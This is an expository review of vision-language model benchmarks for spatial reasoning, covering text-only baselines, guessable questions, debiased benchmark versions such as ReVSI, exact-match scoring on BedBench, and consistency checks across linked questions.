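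CV-Bench is a set of questions about counts, positions, depth and distance in single images, and some of its answers can be guessed from the object names alone. Brown and colleagues looked at the questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

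Larger language models know more, so they should be better at answering questions without seeing the image. Brown and colleagues found this on MMMU, the university-level benchmark, where scores without images rose with larger versions of the same model. On VSI-Bench, scores without video stayed flat. A model can't know in advance that "2" is the best guess there, but it can learn this from training questions generated in the same way. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made from other rooms with VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 without, so much of the apparent progress in spatial understanding did not depend on seeing the video.

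### Pairing each question with a second image

Yash Goyal and colleagues addressed the problem in VQA v2, the 2017 version of the VQA dataset, by pairing questions with complementary images that lead to different answers. For the desk described earlier, the question "Is the mug to the left of the laptop?" would appear once with the original photograph and once with a photograph in which the mug is on the right. A model without access to the photographs can't tell the two items apart, so it can't average more than 50% on such pairs, whatever it has learned about desks.

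Each pair requires a second image, which usually doesn't exist for scanned rooms. VSI-Bench uses videos that other researchers had already recorded, so its designers couldn't add a chair to a room and film it again. Researchers who build a benchmark from existing recordings can still drop or reword questions, but they first have to find the ones that models can answer without using the images.

### Blind scores on spatial benchmarks

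In *OVO-S-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 questions and answer options from 13 spatial benchmarks without any images or video. They used all the questions from their own benchmark and a fifth of those from each of the others. The table shows eight of the results.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Text only | Difference | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial-Bench | 25.0% | 67.5% | +42.5 | 728 |
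| STI-Bench | 20.0% | 37.1% | +17.1 | 413 |
| ViewSpatial-Bench | 25.9% | 34.1% | +8.2 | 1,143 |
| MindCube | 32.5% | 39.7% | +7.2 | 4,231 |
| OVO-S-Bench | 31.3% | 37.1% | +5.8 | 1,680 |
| ERQA | 26.1% | 27.7% | +1.6 | 119 |
| MMSI-Bench | 27.0% | 25.8% | −1.2 | 190 |
| VSI-Bench | 29.3% | 27.1% | −2.2 | 498 |

EmbSpatial-Bench tests simple spatial relations in single images, such as left, above and close. GPT-4V, an early VLM, scored 36% on it with the images, and GPT-5.4 scored about twice that without them. On ViewSpatial-Bench, GPT-5.4 without images came within a point of the 35.0% that GPT-4o scored with them. When a newer model scores higher than an older one on these benchmarks, the gain may come from better guessing.

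VSI-Bench has the lowest text-only result in the table relative to guessing, but that result may understate how well a model can do without the images. The sample of 498 is exactly a fifth of the benchmark's 2,490 multiple-choice questions, so it presumably left out the counting questions, where always answering "2" works well. GPT-5.4 also had no chance to learn the patterns in the other answers.

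A below-chance score without the visual input doesn't show that a test is free of clues in its wording either. While building OVO-S-Bench, Li and colleagues used a text-only model to flag questions it could answer from the wording, then revised or dropped them. In the finished benchmark, GPT-5.4 without video got 9.5% of the questions about changed objects right, against 25% for guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which leaves behind questions whose most plausible-sounding option is wrong. A model that learned to avoid its first choice and picked at random from the other three would score (1 − 0.095) / 3, or about 30%, still without the video.

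### Training a text-only model on the test

Brown and colleagues designed their Test-set Stress-Test to find patterns that a model could learn. On VSI-Bench it works as follows:

1. Remove the videos, keep the text of the 5,130 questions and their answer options, and divide the questions at random into five groups, called folds, of 1,026 each.
2. Train a text-only language model on four of the folds, with the correct answers.
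3. Have the trained model answer the questions in the remaining fold, which it has never seen.
4. Start again from the untrained model with a different fold left out, until every question has a score.
5. Average the scores and compare the result with the score of the same model before any training.

The language model is Qwen2-7B. Its score on a multiple-choice question is the probability it gives the correct option, and its score on a numerical question is the MRA of its answer. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor, so computing time is no reason to skip it.

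The model's score before training on the test measures what it already knows or can infer from the wording, while the increase after training measures what it can learn about one part of the test from the rest.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change (from unrounded scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
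| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The training can reveal a difference between benchmarks that an ordinary blind test misses, as a comparison of VSI-Bench and MMStar shows. MMStar's questions were chosen to require the image. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the two benchmarks looked similar on an ordinary blind test. Training then raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions.

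MMMU differs because its questions come from many subjects and follow no common template, so learning the answers to some of them helps little with the others. How little depends somewhat on the scoring rule. The change was −0.7 when Brown and colleagues averaged probabilities, but the trained model gained 5.4 points when they counted correct answers, so training may still help a little. MMMU is still not a good test of vision, because GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to knowledge from pretraining.

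One objection is that the text-only model has an unfair advantage, because it studies the correct answers to four-fifths of the test and the models under evaluation do not. Brown and colleagues accept this and present the result as an audit of the benchmark. It measures how much a model could exploit patterns in the test, though a particular model may not exploit them at all. Questions about the same room could also end up in different folds, which would let the model learn about specific rooms instead of general patterns. When the team kept all the questions about a room in one fold, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

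They also built a faster version with a random forest, a simple statistical model that combines many decision trees. Its inputs include the average size of each kind of object in the training folds. Without seeing a video, it scored 61.4 on VSI-Bench's object-size questions, about as well as people who watched the videos. It relied almost entirely on the typical size of each category. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench, for example, average 90 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so "90 cm" is nearly always close to the right answer.

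### What it costs to remove the guessable questions

Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%), producing a smaller set called VSI-Bench-Debiased. For each type of question, the filters identify easily predicted answers, such as an object size close to the average for its category.

The table shows the scores of LLaVA-Video-7B after its training on the 10,000 similar questions.

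| | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing 54% of the questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the gap widened because of which questions were removed. But the blind score of 32.0 is still well above the 20.3 that the same model scored on the reduced set before training, so some shortcuts remain. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their stress test on the reduced set to find out how many. The gap widened by more than three points for only two of the seven models they tested, and it shrank slightly for LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

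The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 2% of the easy relative-direction questions and 86% of the medium ones, leaving only 54 medium questions, too few to tell most models apart. Because the mix changed, average scores on the reduced and original sets are not directly comparable. Brown and colleagues release the reduced set as a separate benchmark for this reason.

There is also no single correct list of questions to remove. The language model and the random forest produced lists with 68 questions in common out of 1,132, although part of the difference may come from their different methods of ranking the questions.

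Some developers now report scores on both the original and debiased versions of VSI-Bench. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that two models trained for spatial tasks scored 62.7 and 63.3 on the original and 56.4 and 57.0 on the debiased version. The paper interprets each model's drop of only 6.3 points as a sign of robust spatial ability. This is smaller than LLaVA-Video-7B's 8.4-point drop, which is consistent with that interpretation. Blind scores for the same two models on the debiased version would be stronger evidence, because they would show how much of the models' performance requires the video.

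### Answers about images that nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues reported in *Mirage* (March 2026) that leading models kept, on average, 70–80% of their benchmark scores when the images were missing. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks and divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them.

None of the six is a spatial benchmark. MMMU-Pro and Video-MMMU cover academic subjects, Video-MME covers video of all kinds, and VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover medicine and microscopy. Expert questions like these give models many chances to answer from prior knowledge instead of the image, so we can't assume the 70–80% figure applies to spatial tests.

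The ratio also needs careful interpretation, because guessing alone produces a high value. If a model scores 60% on a four-choice test with images and guesses without them, its ratio is 0.25 / 0.60, or 0.42. On a yes/no test such as VQA-RAD, a model that scores 75% with images would have a ratio of 0.67 if it guessed without them. The ratio produced by guessing also falls as models improve. At 90% accuracy with images on a four-choice test, it is 0.28, so a better model can look more dependent on the image just because it gets more questions right.

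Asadi and colleagues report how many questions each of three models answered correctly without images, which is enough to calculate a fairer ratio. The last column below gives the ratio of the two chance-corrected scores, assuming four answer options per question for MMMU-Pro and five for MedXpertQA-MM.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Ratio after chance correction |
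|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The finding still holds after the correction, but the effect is smaller. Without the images, these models kept between about a third and two-thirds of their above-chance accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also write that, in every case, models scored more without images than the images added. By their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM is an exception, since it scored 37.9% without the images and the images added 39.9 points.

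The wording of a blind test can change its result. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on patterns it doesn't use when told to guess. But they also told the model to write down its reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. To measure how much of an ordinary score depends on the image, an evaluator should remove the image and leave the ordinary instructions unchanged.

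The models rarely pointed out that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues asked a range of models 200 questions about images that did not exist, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the instructions included a common line telling the model to rely on the visual evidence, most models described such details 90–100% of the time. If a bug in an evaluation script drops the images, the script will probably still produce a plausible score and no error message.

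Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This cut MMMU-Pro from 1,730 questions to 428. Much of that loss would occur even if every question required the image. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of the questions. The remaining questions are also a skewed sample. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the whole of MicroVQA but 15.4% on the cleaned version, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Li and colleagues saw the same side effect in OVO-S-Bench. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned sets only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

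### Questions that the frames cannot answer

A test can also have the opposite fault, where the model needs the video but the part it receives doesn't contain the answer. VSI-Bench's reference answers describe the whole room, but evaluators often give the model only 16, 32 or 64 still frames. Zhang and colleagues checked how many questions remain answerable, meaning that every object in the question appears in at least one frame.

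| Task | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Object size | 86% | 96% | 98% |
| Absolute distance | 77% | 92% | 97% |
| Relative direction | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Relative distance | 55% | 80% | 92% |
| Appearance order | 37% | 63% | 79% |

Even an answerable question can have the wrong reference answer. If a room has four chairs but the 16 frames show only three, a model that correctly counts the visible chairs will answer "3" and lose credit. With 16 frames, the reference answer was still correct for 77% of the counting questions.

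The original evaluation gave most models 16 or 32 frames, so some errors were unavoidable. Extra frames make hundreds more questions answerable, yet they barely changed the scores in that evaluation, possibly because the models were getting little information from the frames they already had.

The scans caused further errors. Some reconstructions lack objects that are clearly visible in the video, and others give doors and windows implausible heights. Zhang and colleagues therefore rebuilt the benchmark from the videos. They relabelled the objects by hand in 381 scenes, drew new boxes around them and traced the outlines of the rooms. They then chose sets of 16, 32 and 64 frames from each video and recorded which objects appear in each set. An object counted as visible if it filled more than 5% of at least one frame, and a person decided the remaining cases. Each set has its own questions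 and reference answers, but the 16-frame sets have no questions about room size or routes, because so few frames rarely show enough of the room.

The new benchmark, ReVSI, also has fewer shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues added counting questions with the answer "1" and questions about the combined number of two kinds of object. They dropped beds and toilets from the size questions because their sizes vary little. They also removed distances under 1 m, because two objects that close together often appear in the same frame, where a model can compare them in the flat image. Always giving the most frequent answer now scores 52% on counting, down from 62%, but 40% on absolute distance, up from 32%.

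The table compares scores on the two benchmarks. The averages cover the seven tasks that both contain.

| | Counting, VSI-Bench | Counting, ReVSI | Average, VSI-Bench | Average, ReVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 62.1 | 52.2 | 36.9 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 60.1 | 57.2 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 56.2 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.9 | 43.8 | 60.8 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.0 | 46.9 | 61.8 | 53.3 |
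| Cambrian-S-7B (trained for spatial tasks) | 73.2 | 48.4 | 65.7 | 49.1 |

Cambrian-S-7B falls from first to last among the five models, and Gemini 3 Pro rises from fourth to first. Three of the models count worse on ReVSI than a program that always gives the most frequent answer. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy training data and reliance on typical answers. The table can't separate these causes from the effects of new wording, new scenes and corrected reference answers, because all three changes came at once. It does show that a ranking on VSI-Bench may not hold for other questions about the same kinds of rooms.

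Researchers have been slow to switch from VSI-Bench to ReVSI. *SpatialSpeak* (September 2026) used ReVSI as its main spatial benchmark and reported VSI-Bench alongside it, but two months later *SpatialMind* (2026) still presented scores of 71.5 and 72.3 on the original VSI-Bench as its main results.

### Removing the object or changing its size

Zhang and colleagues knew which frames show which objects, so they could run a more precise test than removing the whole video. For 997 counting questions, they kept only frames in which the object being counted doesn't appear, so the correct count is zero but the rest of the room is still there. They also tried the same questions with an entirely black video.

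| Share of answers that were "0" | Object removed | Black video |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.5% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Cambrian-S-7B | 1.1% | 0.0% |

The black video is too easy a control for the stronger models. Qwen3-VL-32B never reported an object in a black video, but it reported the missing object about half the time when shown an ordinary room without it. InternVL3.5 consistently answered "2", the most common answer in VSI-Bench, to the black video. Models trained on questions in the style of VSI-Bench almost never answered "0". This may be partly because VSI-Bench leaves out counts below two, so training data built the same way would contain no zeros.

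Zhang and colleagues repeated the black-video test with questions about object size. InternVL3.5-8B scored 65.0 with the real videos and 50.3 with black ones, so it can get most of its score by guessing typical sizes. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.3 with the real videos and 0.7 with black ones. The low score shows that it detects when a video is black, but it could still be relying on typical sizes when a video shows a familiar object, such as a refrigerator.

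To check that a model's answers about size depend on the image, an evaluator has to show it objects of unusual sizes. *From Indoor to Open World* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with computer-generated rooms, keeping each room's layout but changing the scale of the objects in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on object size fell from 54.7 to 28.3, while people's scores fell only slightly. The model's distance estimates also got worse, though by less, perhaps because it was judging distances from the sizes it assumed the objects had.

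Such a test is fair only if the scene contains a clue to its scale. Suppose a video shows a miniature room with a one-third-scale bed, about 70 cm long. With no other clue, the room could pass for full-sized, like the doll's house mentioned earlier, and "2 m" would be a sensible answer. If a real cat is lying beside the bed, the scale is obvious, and a model that still answers "2 m" is probably giving the length of a typical bed.

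### What a blind score can establish

A high score without images shows that the tested model can get many answers from the questions alone, but not that it ignores the images when it has them. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered more than 40% of MMMU-Pro correctly without images. On the 428 questions that neither they nor Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer that way, they scored 67.1% and 72.8% with the images, according to Asadi and colleagues, which they could hardly have done without using them. When a model answers a question correctly both with and without the image, the two scores can't show whether it used the image when it had it.

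In 2024, *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* by Wang, Ming and colleagues studied this overlap with a benchmark called SpatialEval. Its maps, mazes and grids of animals come both as pictures and as text, and either version is enough to answer the questions. The team gave models the text with the correct picture, an unrelated picture, random noise or no picture, and concluded that models rely less on the picture when the text is sufficient. A high score without the picture is not a flaw in this design, since the text is meant to be sufficient. Models of that time often did worse with only the picture than with only the text. On the grids, the language model Mistral-7B scored 62.1% from the text, while LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, a VLM built on it, scored 47.1% from the picture.

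A small gap between the scores with and without images is ambiguous too. On OpenBench, the outdoor video benchmark that Wu and colleagues built, video added 22.6 points to people's scores, 12.4 to Gemini's and only 2.2 to GPT's. They interpreted this as a sign that the models rely heavily on expectations from language. But GPT-5 averaged only 29.7 with the video, so it can't have been getting many answers from the text alone, and a model that fails to extract distances from a video would show the same small gap. Another experiment supports that explanation. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the 3D positions of two objects, the movement of the camera and the formula for combining them, its score on distance questions rose from 19.2 to 98.8.

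A low blind score, such as the near-chance result on VSI-Bench, shows only that the tested model, without training, could not answer most of the questions from the text alone. The score also doesn't reveal how the model used the image when it had one. A model might judge which object is nearer by picking the one lower in the picture, which often works for objects on a floor but fails for a lamp on a ceiling. Brown and colleagues point out that no test on the text alone can detect a shortcut that involves the image. To detect this one, an evaluator would have to include scenes in which the lower object is farther away and check whether the model's answers change accordingly.

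## What separate answers leave out about an arrangement of objects

Many arrangements of the same objects can fit one correct answer, and on a small board it is possible to count them.

### How many arrangements fit the same answers

Suppose a board has four rows and four columns, and each square holds at most one object. A mug can stand on any of 16 squares, which leaves 15 for a laptop, 14 for a lamp, 13 for a phone and 12 for a bunch of keys. The number of possible arrangements is

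16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 = 524,160

Eighteen yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 arrangements, and nineteen at most 524,288, so it takes at least 19 answers to identify the arrangement on this board. Nineteen are enough only if every question splits the remaining possibilities almost exactly in half, and benchmark writers don't choose their questions that way. VSI-Bench has about 18 questions per video. Some of its answers are numbers, which carry more information than a yes or no, but a furnished room also has far more possible arrangements than the board.

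More questions of the same kind may not help either. Here is one board, seen from above:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back row | | laptop | | keys |
| Second row | mug | | | |
| Third row | | | lamp | |
| Front row | | phone | | |

And here is another:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back row | | phone | | |
| Second row | | | lamp | keys |
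| Third row | | laptop | | |
| Front row | mug | | | |

Every left/right question has the same answer on both boards, yet each of the five objects is on a different square in the second board, and the phone has moved from in front of the laptop to behind it. The mug, the lamp and the keys can each be in any of four rows, and the laptop and phone can be arranged in their shared column in 12 ways, so 4 × 4 × 4 × 12 = 768 boards share these left/right answers.

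Answers to questions about front and behind would determine the position of every object on the first board, because its objects occupy every row and every column. A real desk has no squares, so even a full set of answers to both kinds of question would not determine the distances between objects. The mug could be 5 cm or 50 cm from the laptop.

### When every part has to be right

Five objects form ten pairs. If a model gets the relation right for 90% of pairs, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To get all ten right 90% of the time, it would need to be right on about 99% of pairs. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and a model that is right on 90% of pairs would get all 45 right with probability 0.9⁴⁵, which is less than 1%.

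Real errors are rarely independent, so the share of boards a model gets entirely right can be higher or lower than independence would predict. A model that gets every pair wrong on one board in ten and makes no mistakes on the rest gets 90% of pairs and 90% of boards right. A model that makes exactly one mistake on every board also gets 90% of pairs right, but no boards. Accuracy on pairs is the same for both models, so to tell them apart an evaluator has to score by exact match, which gives credit only if every part of the answer is correct.

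BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026, lets researchers compare single judgments with exact answers about the same objects. A program joins 10 to 15 cubes into one object, draws it from two opposite sides, and discards it if its checks find the two views ambiguous. Twelve of the 13 tasks use these objects, and the last uses scenes of boxes and cylinders. BedBench tested 12 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, GLM and Kimi families, and four commercial models: GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thirty volunteers each answered one question per task.

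The table shows seven of the tasks. The model column gives the best score that any model reached on that task.

| Question | People | Best model | Always the most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the object fit in this container? | 73.3% | 91.6% | 50.0% |
| Is any column more than three cubes high? | 63.3% | 90.0% | 77.0% |
| How many colours does it have? | 83.3% | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| How many cubes does it have? | 76.7% | 40.0% | 34.0% |
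| Which colours are the most common? | 76.7% | 37.0% | 9.0% |
| How many cubes are there of every colour? | 93.3% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| How many cubes do two objects share, and how many does only one have? | 23.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

People did better on the colour counts than on any other task. The 95% interval is wide, from 79% to 98%, because there were 30 answers, but even its lower end is far above the models' scores. The gap is much smaller across all 13 tasks, where people averaged 70.0% and Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, averaged 51.5%.

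Colour counts test whether a model can get several linked facts about one object right at once. They don't describe an arrangement, since two objects of different shapes can have the same counts. The last task in the table comes closer to testing layout because it requires comparing the positions of cubes in two objects, but people found it so hard that the models' low scores on it are difficult to interpret.

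The models were also poor at individual counts, so exact-match scoring does not fully explain the low scores. Without step-by-step reasoning, the 12 downloadable models gave the right number for 32.5% of the colours present in an object. From the error rates for single colours, the team calculated that 0.07% of answers would be fully correct if errors were independent. The actual figure was 0.68%, so errors clustered, but fully correct answers were still very rare. When the team allowed every count to be off by one, 20.9% of answers passed.

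Having to give a long answer didn't explain the errors either. When the team asked about each of the 12 possible colours in a separate question, accuracy on the colours present rose only from 32.5% to 33.2%. None of the combined answers was completely right, partly because the models now reported cubes in about half of the colours that the object didn't have.

### Correct counts that the model does not use

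BedBench then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 800 new objects labelled with their correct colour counts. The model's exact-match score on the 100 test objects rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. A model that knows how many cubes of each colour an object has can also name the most common colours, so its score on that question should have risen to a similar level.

| How the trained model got its information | Most common colours named correctly | Same, on objects whose counts it had got exactly right |
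|---|---|---|
| From the images | 35.0% | 40.8% |
| From its own counts, given as text | 74.2% | 99.4% |

The trained model can almost always find the largest number in a list, but it evidently doesn't make such a list first when it sees only the images.

This result could be a side effect of narrow training, since training on one kind of question often carries over poorly to another, as Wasi and colleagues found with multiple-choice and open questions. But the models' answers were inconsistent even before any training. Across the 12 downloadable models, the colours a model named as most common matched its own counts for 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% by chance. The four commercial models averaged 39.0%.

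When asked for the total number of cubes, the downloadable models gave answers that matched the sum of their own colour counts for only 4.0% of objects, which is no better than chance. These direct answers were right 31.8% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the sums. If a model drew its answers from a single internal description of the object, a mistake in that description would make them wrong but consistent with each other. But when the colour counts were wrong, the models' answers about the most common colour agreed with them only 21.3% of the time.

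### Where the counts get lost

The team ran two more experiments to find out why the models count so badly. In one, they redrew each object's cubes as separate flat squares in the same colours. Qwen3.5-27B, without extra training, gave a fully correct answer for 52.4% of these pictures, compared with 3.0% for the 3D objects. In 187 of the 238 wrong answers for flat squares, the only mistake was reporting one gold square as yellow. If gold and yellow count as the same colour, the scores rise to 89.8% for flat squares and 6.0% for 3D objects.

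This shows that the model can count colours and write the required list. The flat squares remove several difficulties at once, such as cubes hiding parts of other cubes and the need to match two views, so the result doesn't identify what makes the 3D version hard. In 3D, the model reported an average of 14.9 cubes when the true average was 11.4. It may be counting cubes twice when they appear in both views, but the team didn't test this.

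The other experiment used a probe, a small network trained to predict an answer from a model's internal vectors. The team trained one on the image vectors as they enter Qwen3.5-27B's language model. The probe got every colour count right for 65.0% of the test objects, while the model itself did so for 3.0%. The vision encoder therefore passes on enough information to work out the counts in most cases, and much of the failure arises later, in the language model. The training result fits this, since the team changed only the language model.

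The 65.0% and 3.0% scores aren't directly comparable, though, because the probe learned from 800 examples with the correct counts and the untrained model had none. After training on the same 800 objects, the model scored 68.6%, slightly more than the probe. It seems that the language model could use the information but hadn't yet learned to. The counts may also be hard to read from the vectors. A simpler probe, which applied a linear formula to the averaged vectors, recovered only 21.0% of the complete answers, so the better probe was probably doing some of the counting itself.

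The probe doesn't show where in the language model the failure occurs, and the team probed this point in only one model. For Gemma 4 31B, the team instead probed the vision encoder's output, one step earlier, and recovered 44.7%, compared with the model's own 4.0%.

BedBench also left out every Claude model, as well as GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-27B, which had both come out before October. Astra was far ahead of its competitors at finding the odd view of a room, so 7.2% could well be too low an estimate of what the best current models can do.

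### Recovering a layout that is partly hidden

BedBench's objects are designed so that every cube affects what the viewer sees. Lin (2026), in *StateSight*, tested a harder kind of inference, in which the model has to work out a structure that the image doesn't show directly. A program creates a layout, draws it and computes the answer. There are 300 images for each of three tasks:

- A flat, cross-like pattern folds into a cube. Which face ends up opposite the highlighted one?
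- Columns of cubes stand side by side. How many cubes are there, including those hidden behind or underneath others?
- Some squares of a 10-by-10 grid are grey. How many separate grey regions are there, if squares that touch only at a corner don't count as connected?

| | People | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded cube | 80.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Hidden cubes | 68.8% | 33.3% | 18.7% |
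| Grey regions | 64.3% | 28.3% | 7.3% |

The test conditions favoured the people over the models. Thirty adults answered 20 questions of each kind with no time limit and could zoom in on the images, but they weren't allowed to make notes. Lin ran both models with reasoning switched off, capped their answers at 128 and 64 tokens, and gave GPT-5.5 the images at a low level of detail. The scores therefore measure how the models do when they must answer at once. The models might do much better with reasoning on and sharper images.

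On a smaller set of questions, Lin also asked for a derivation with each answer. Automatic sorting classed 64 of the 180 responses as correct, 72 as misreading or misreconstructing the image, and 41 as following a wrong procedure. Some responses about grey regions stated the rule for connecting squares correctly but then merged or split the regions wrongly. These results suggest that reconstruction was the more common problem, though a written derivation may not reflect how the model got its answer.

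StateSight still scores only the final letter or number, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model recovered the layout. A column of three cubes and a column of one contain four cubes in total, and so do two columns of two. A model that confuses these layouts still gets the total right and receives full credit. Lin generated the height of every column for a companion dataset, so an evaluator could ask for the heights and check each one.

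### The same relation in different words

If a model knows that the blender is to the left of the cupcake, it should also be able to say that the cupcake is to the right of the blender. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, tested this with a dataset called TableTest. They took 64 small objects, such as a telephone and a banana, and placed every possible pair side by side on an otherwise empty table, in both orders, which produced 4,032 images. They asked about each image in eight ways.

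The three models were small, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and are now old. Each could name at least 96% of the objects when shown them one at a time.

| Task | InstructBLIP | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a statement is true or false | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| Choose a true statement from four | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Choose a false statement from four | 38% | 44% | 43% |
| Answer "to the left of or to the right of?" | 51% | 98% | 85% |
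| The same, with "inside of" as an extra option | 31% | 97% | 90% |
| Name both objects in "The … is to the left of the …" | 36% | 26% | 39% |
| Name the object on one side of the table | 47% | 88% | 89% |
| Fill in "left" or "right" | 52% | 74% | 84% |

In the two tasks with four statements, two of the four are always acceptable, so guessing gives 50%. Llama 3.2 is almost perfect when asked to choose between left and right (the fourth task), but does worse than guessing when asked to pick out a false statement about the same picture (the third). An evaluator who used only the fourth task would have concluded that the model had mastered left and right, and would have concluded the opposite from the third alone.

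Difficulty with the instructions can't explain all of this, because the models could mostly do the tasks from text but not reliably from a picture. When Khemlani and colleagues replaced each image with two sentences saying which object was on which side, Llama 3.2 correctly chose a false statement 85% of the time and correctly named both objects 96% of the time.

Some of the errors suggest a preference for one answer. Together the models judged 88% of true statements correctly but only 66% of false ones, so they leaned towards "true". InstructBLIP filled in "left" or "right" correctly 92% of the time when the sentence began with the object on the left, but only 12% of the time when it began with the object on the right. A model that almost always answers "left" would get the same scores.

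Khemlani and colleagues didn't test people on these tasks because they assumed people would be close to perfect. That assumption is reasonable for images this simple. The bigger question is whether current models still behave this way, and answering it requires running the same kind of check on newer models.

### What linked questions repair

A defender of visual question answering can argue that these faults come from asking too few questions or scoring each one separately. Evaluators can ask several questions whose answers depend on one another and check whether the answers are consistent.

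Checking a model's answers against each other can reveal guessing, even if the evaluator does not know the true order of the objects. Suppose five objects stand in a row and a model answers a left/right question about each of the ten pairs. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, but only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 match a possible order. The rest contain a contradiction, such as the mug being left of the laptop, the laptop left of the lamp and the lamp left of the mug. A model that guessed at random would therefore contradict itself about 88% of the time.

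*HallusionBench* (2023) groups related questions about one figure, such as whether the left line is longer than, shorter than or equal to the right one, and treats a model as inconsistent if it gets only some of them right. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) asks about each pair of objects in both directions, so a scene with three objects yields six questions. It also compares images in which objects have changed places.

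Consistency checks have exposed weaknesses that accuracy on separate questions can hide. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions rarely changed their yes/no judgment when "left" became "right" in the question, which is consistent with the bias towards "true" in TableTest. *Lost in Space?* (2026) showed models two photographs of a scene and asked how the camera had moved between them. Swapping the photographs should reverse the answer. GPT-5 reversed it in 59.7% of 300 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

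*From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) compared models' answers with the 3D coordinates the same models had given for the objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers agreed with its own coordinates on 82.85% of multiple-choice questions about distance, but on only 28.64% of questions that asked for a number. Part of that difference is expected, because a rough idea of the layout is enough to choose the nearer of two objects, while a number has to match much more closely.

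Newer models do considerably better. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on linked questions about scanned rooms. One kind asks for two distances and which is greater. The other asks what someone standing at a stool and facing a washing machine would see to one side, then asks the same with the two objects swapped, so the correct answers are mirror images. In one condition the models received photographs that showed everything they needed, and in the other they had to move around to find it.

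The stronger models almost never contradicted themselves about distance. The table shows how often the mirrored answers did not match. Guessing would produce a mismatch 75% of the time.

| | With the photographs provided | When exploring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.9% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26.4% | 36.7% |
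| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.8% | 91.1% |
| SenseNova-SI-1.2-8B (trained for spatial tasks) | 90.6% | 86.8% |

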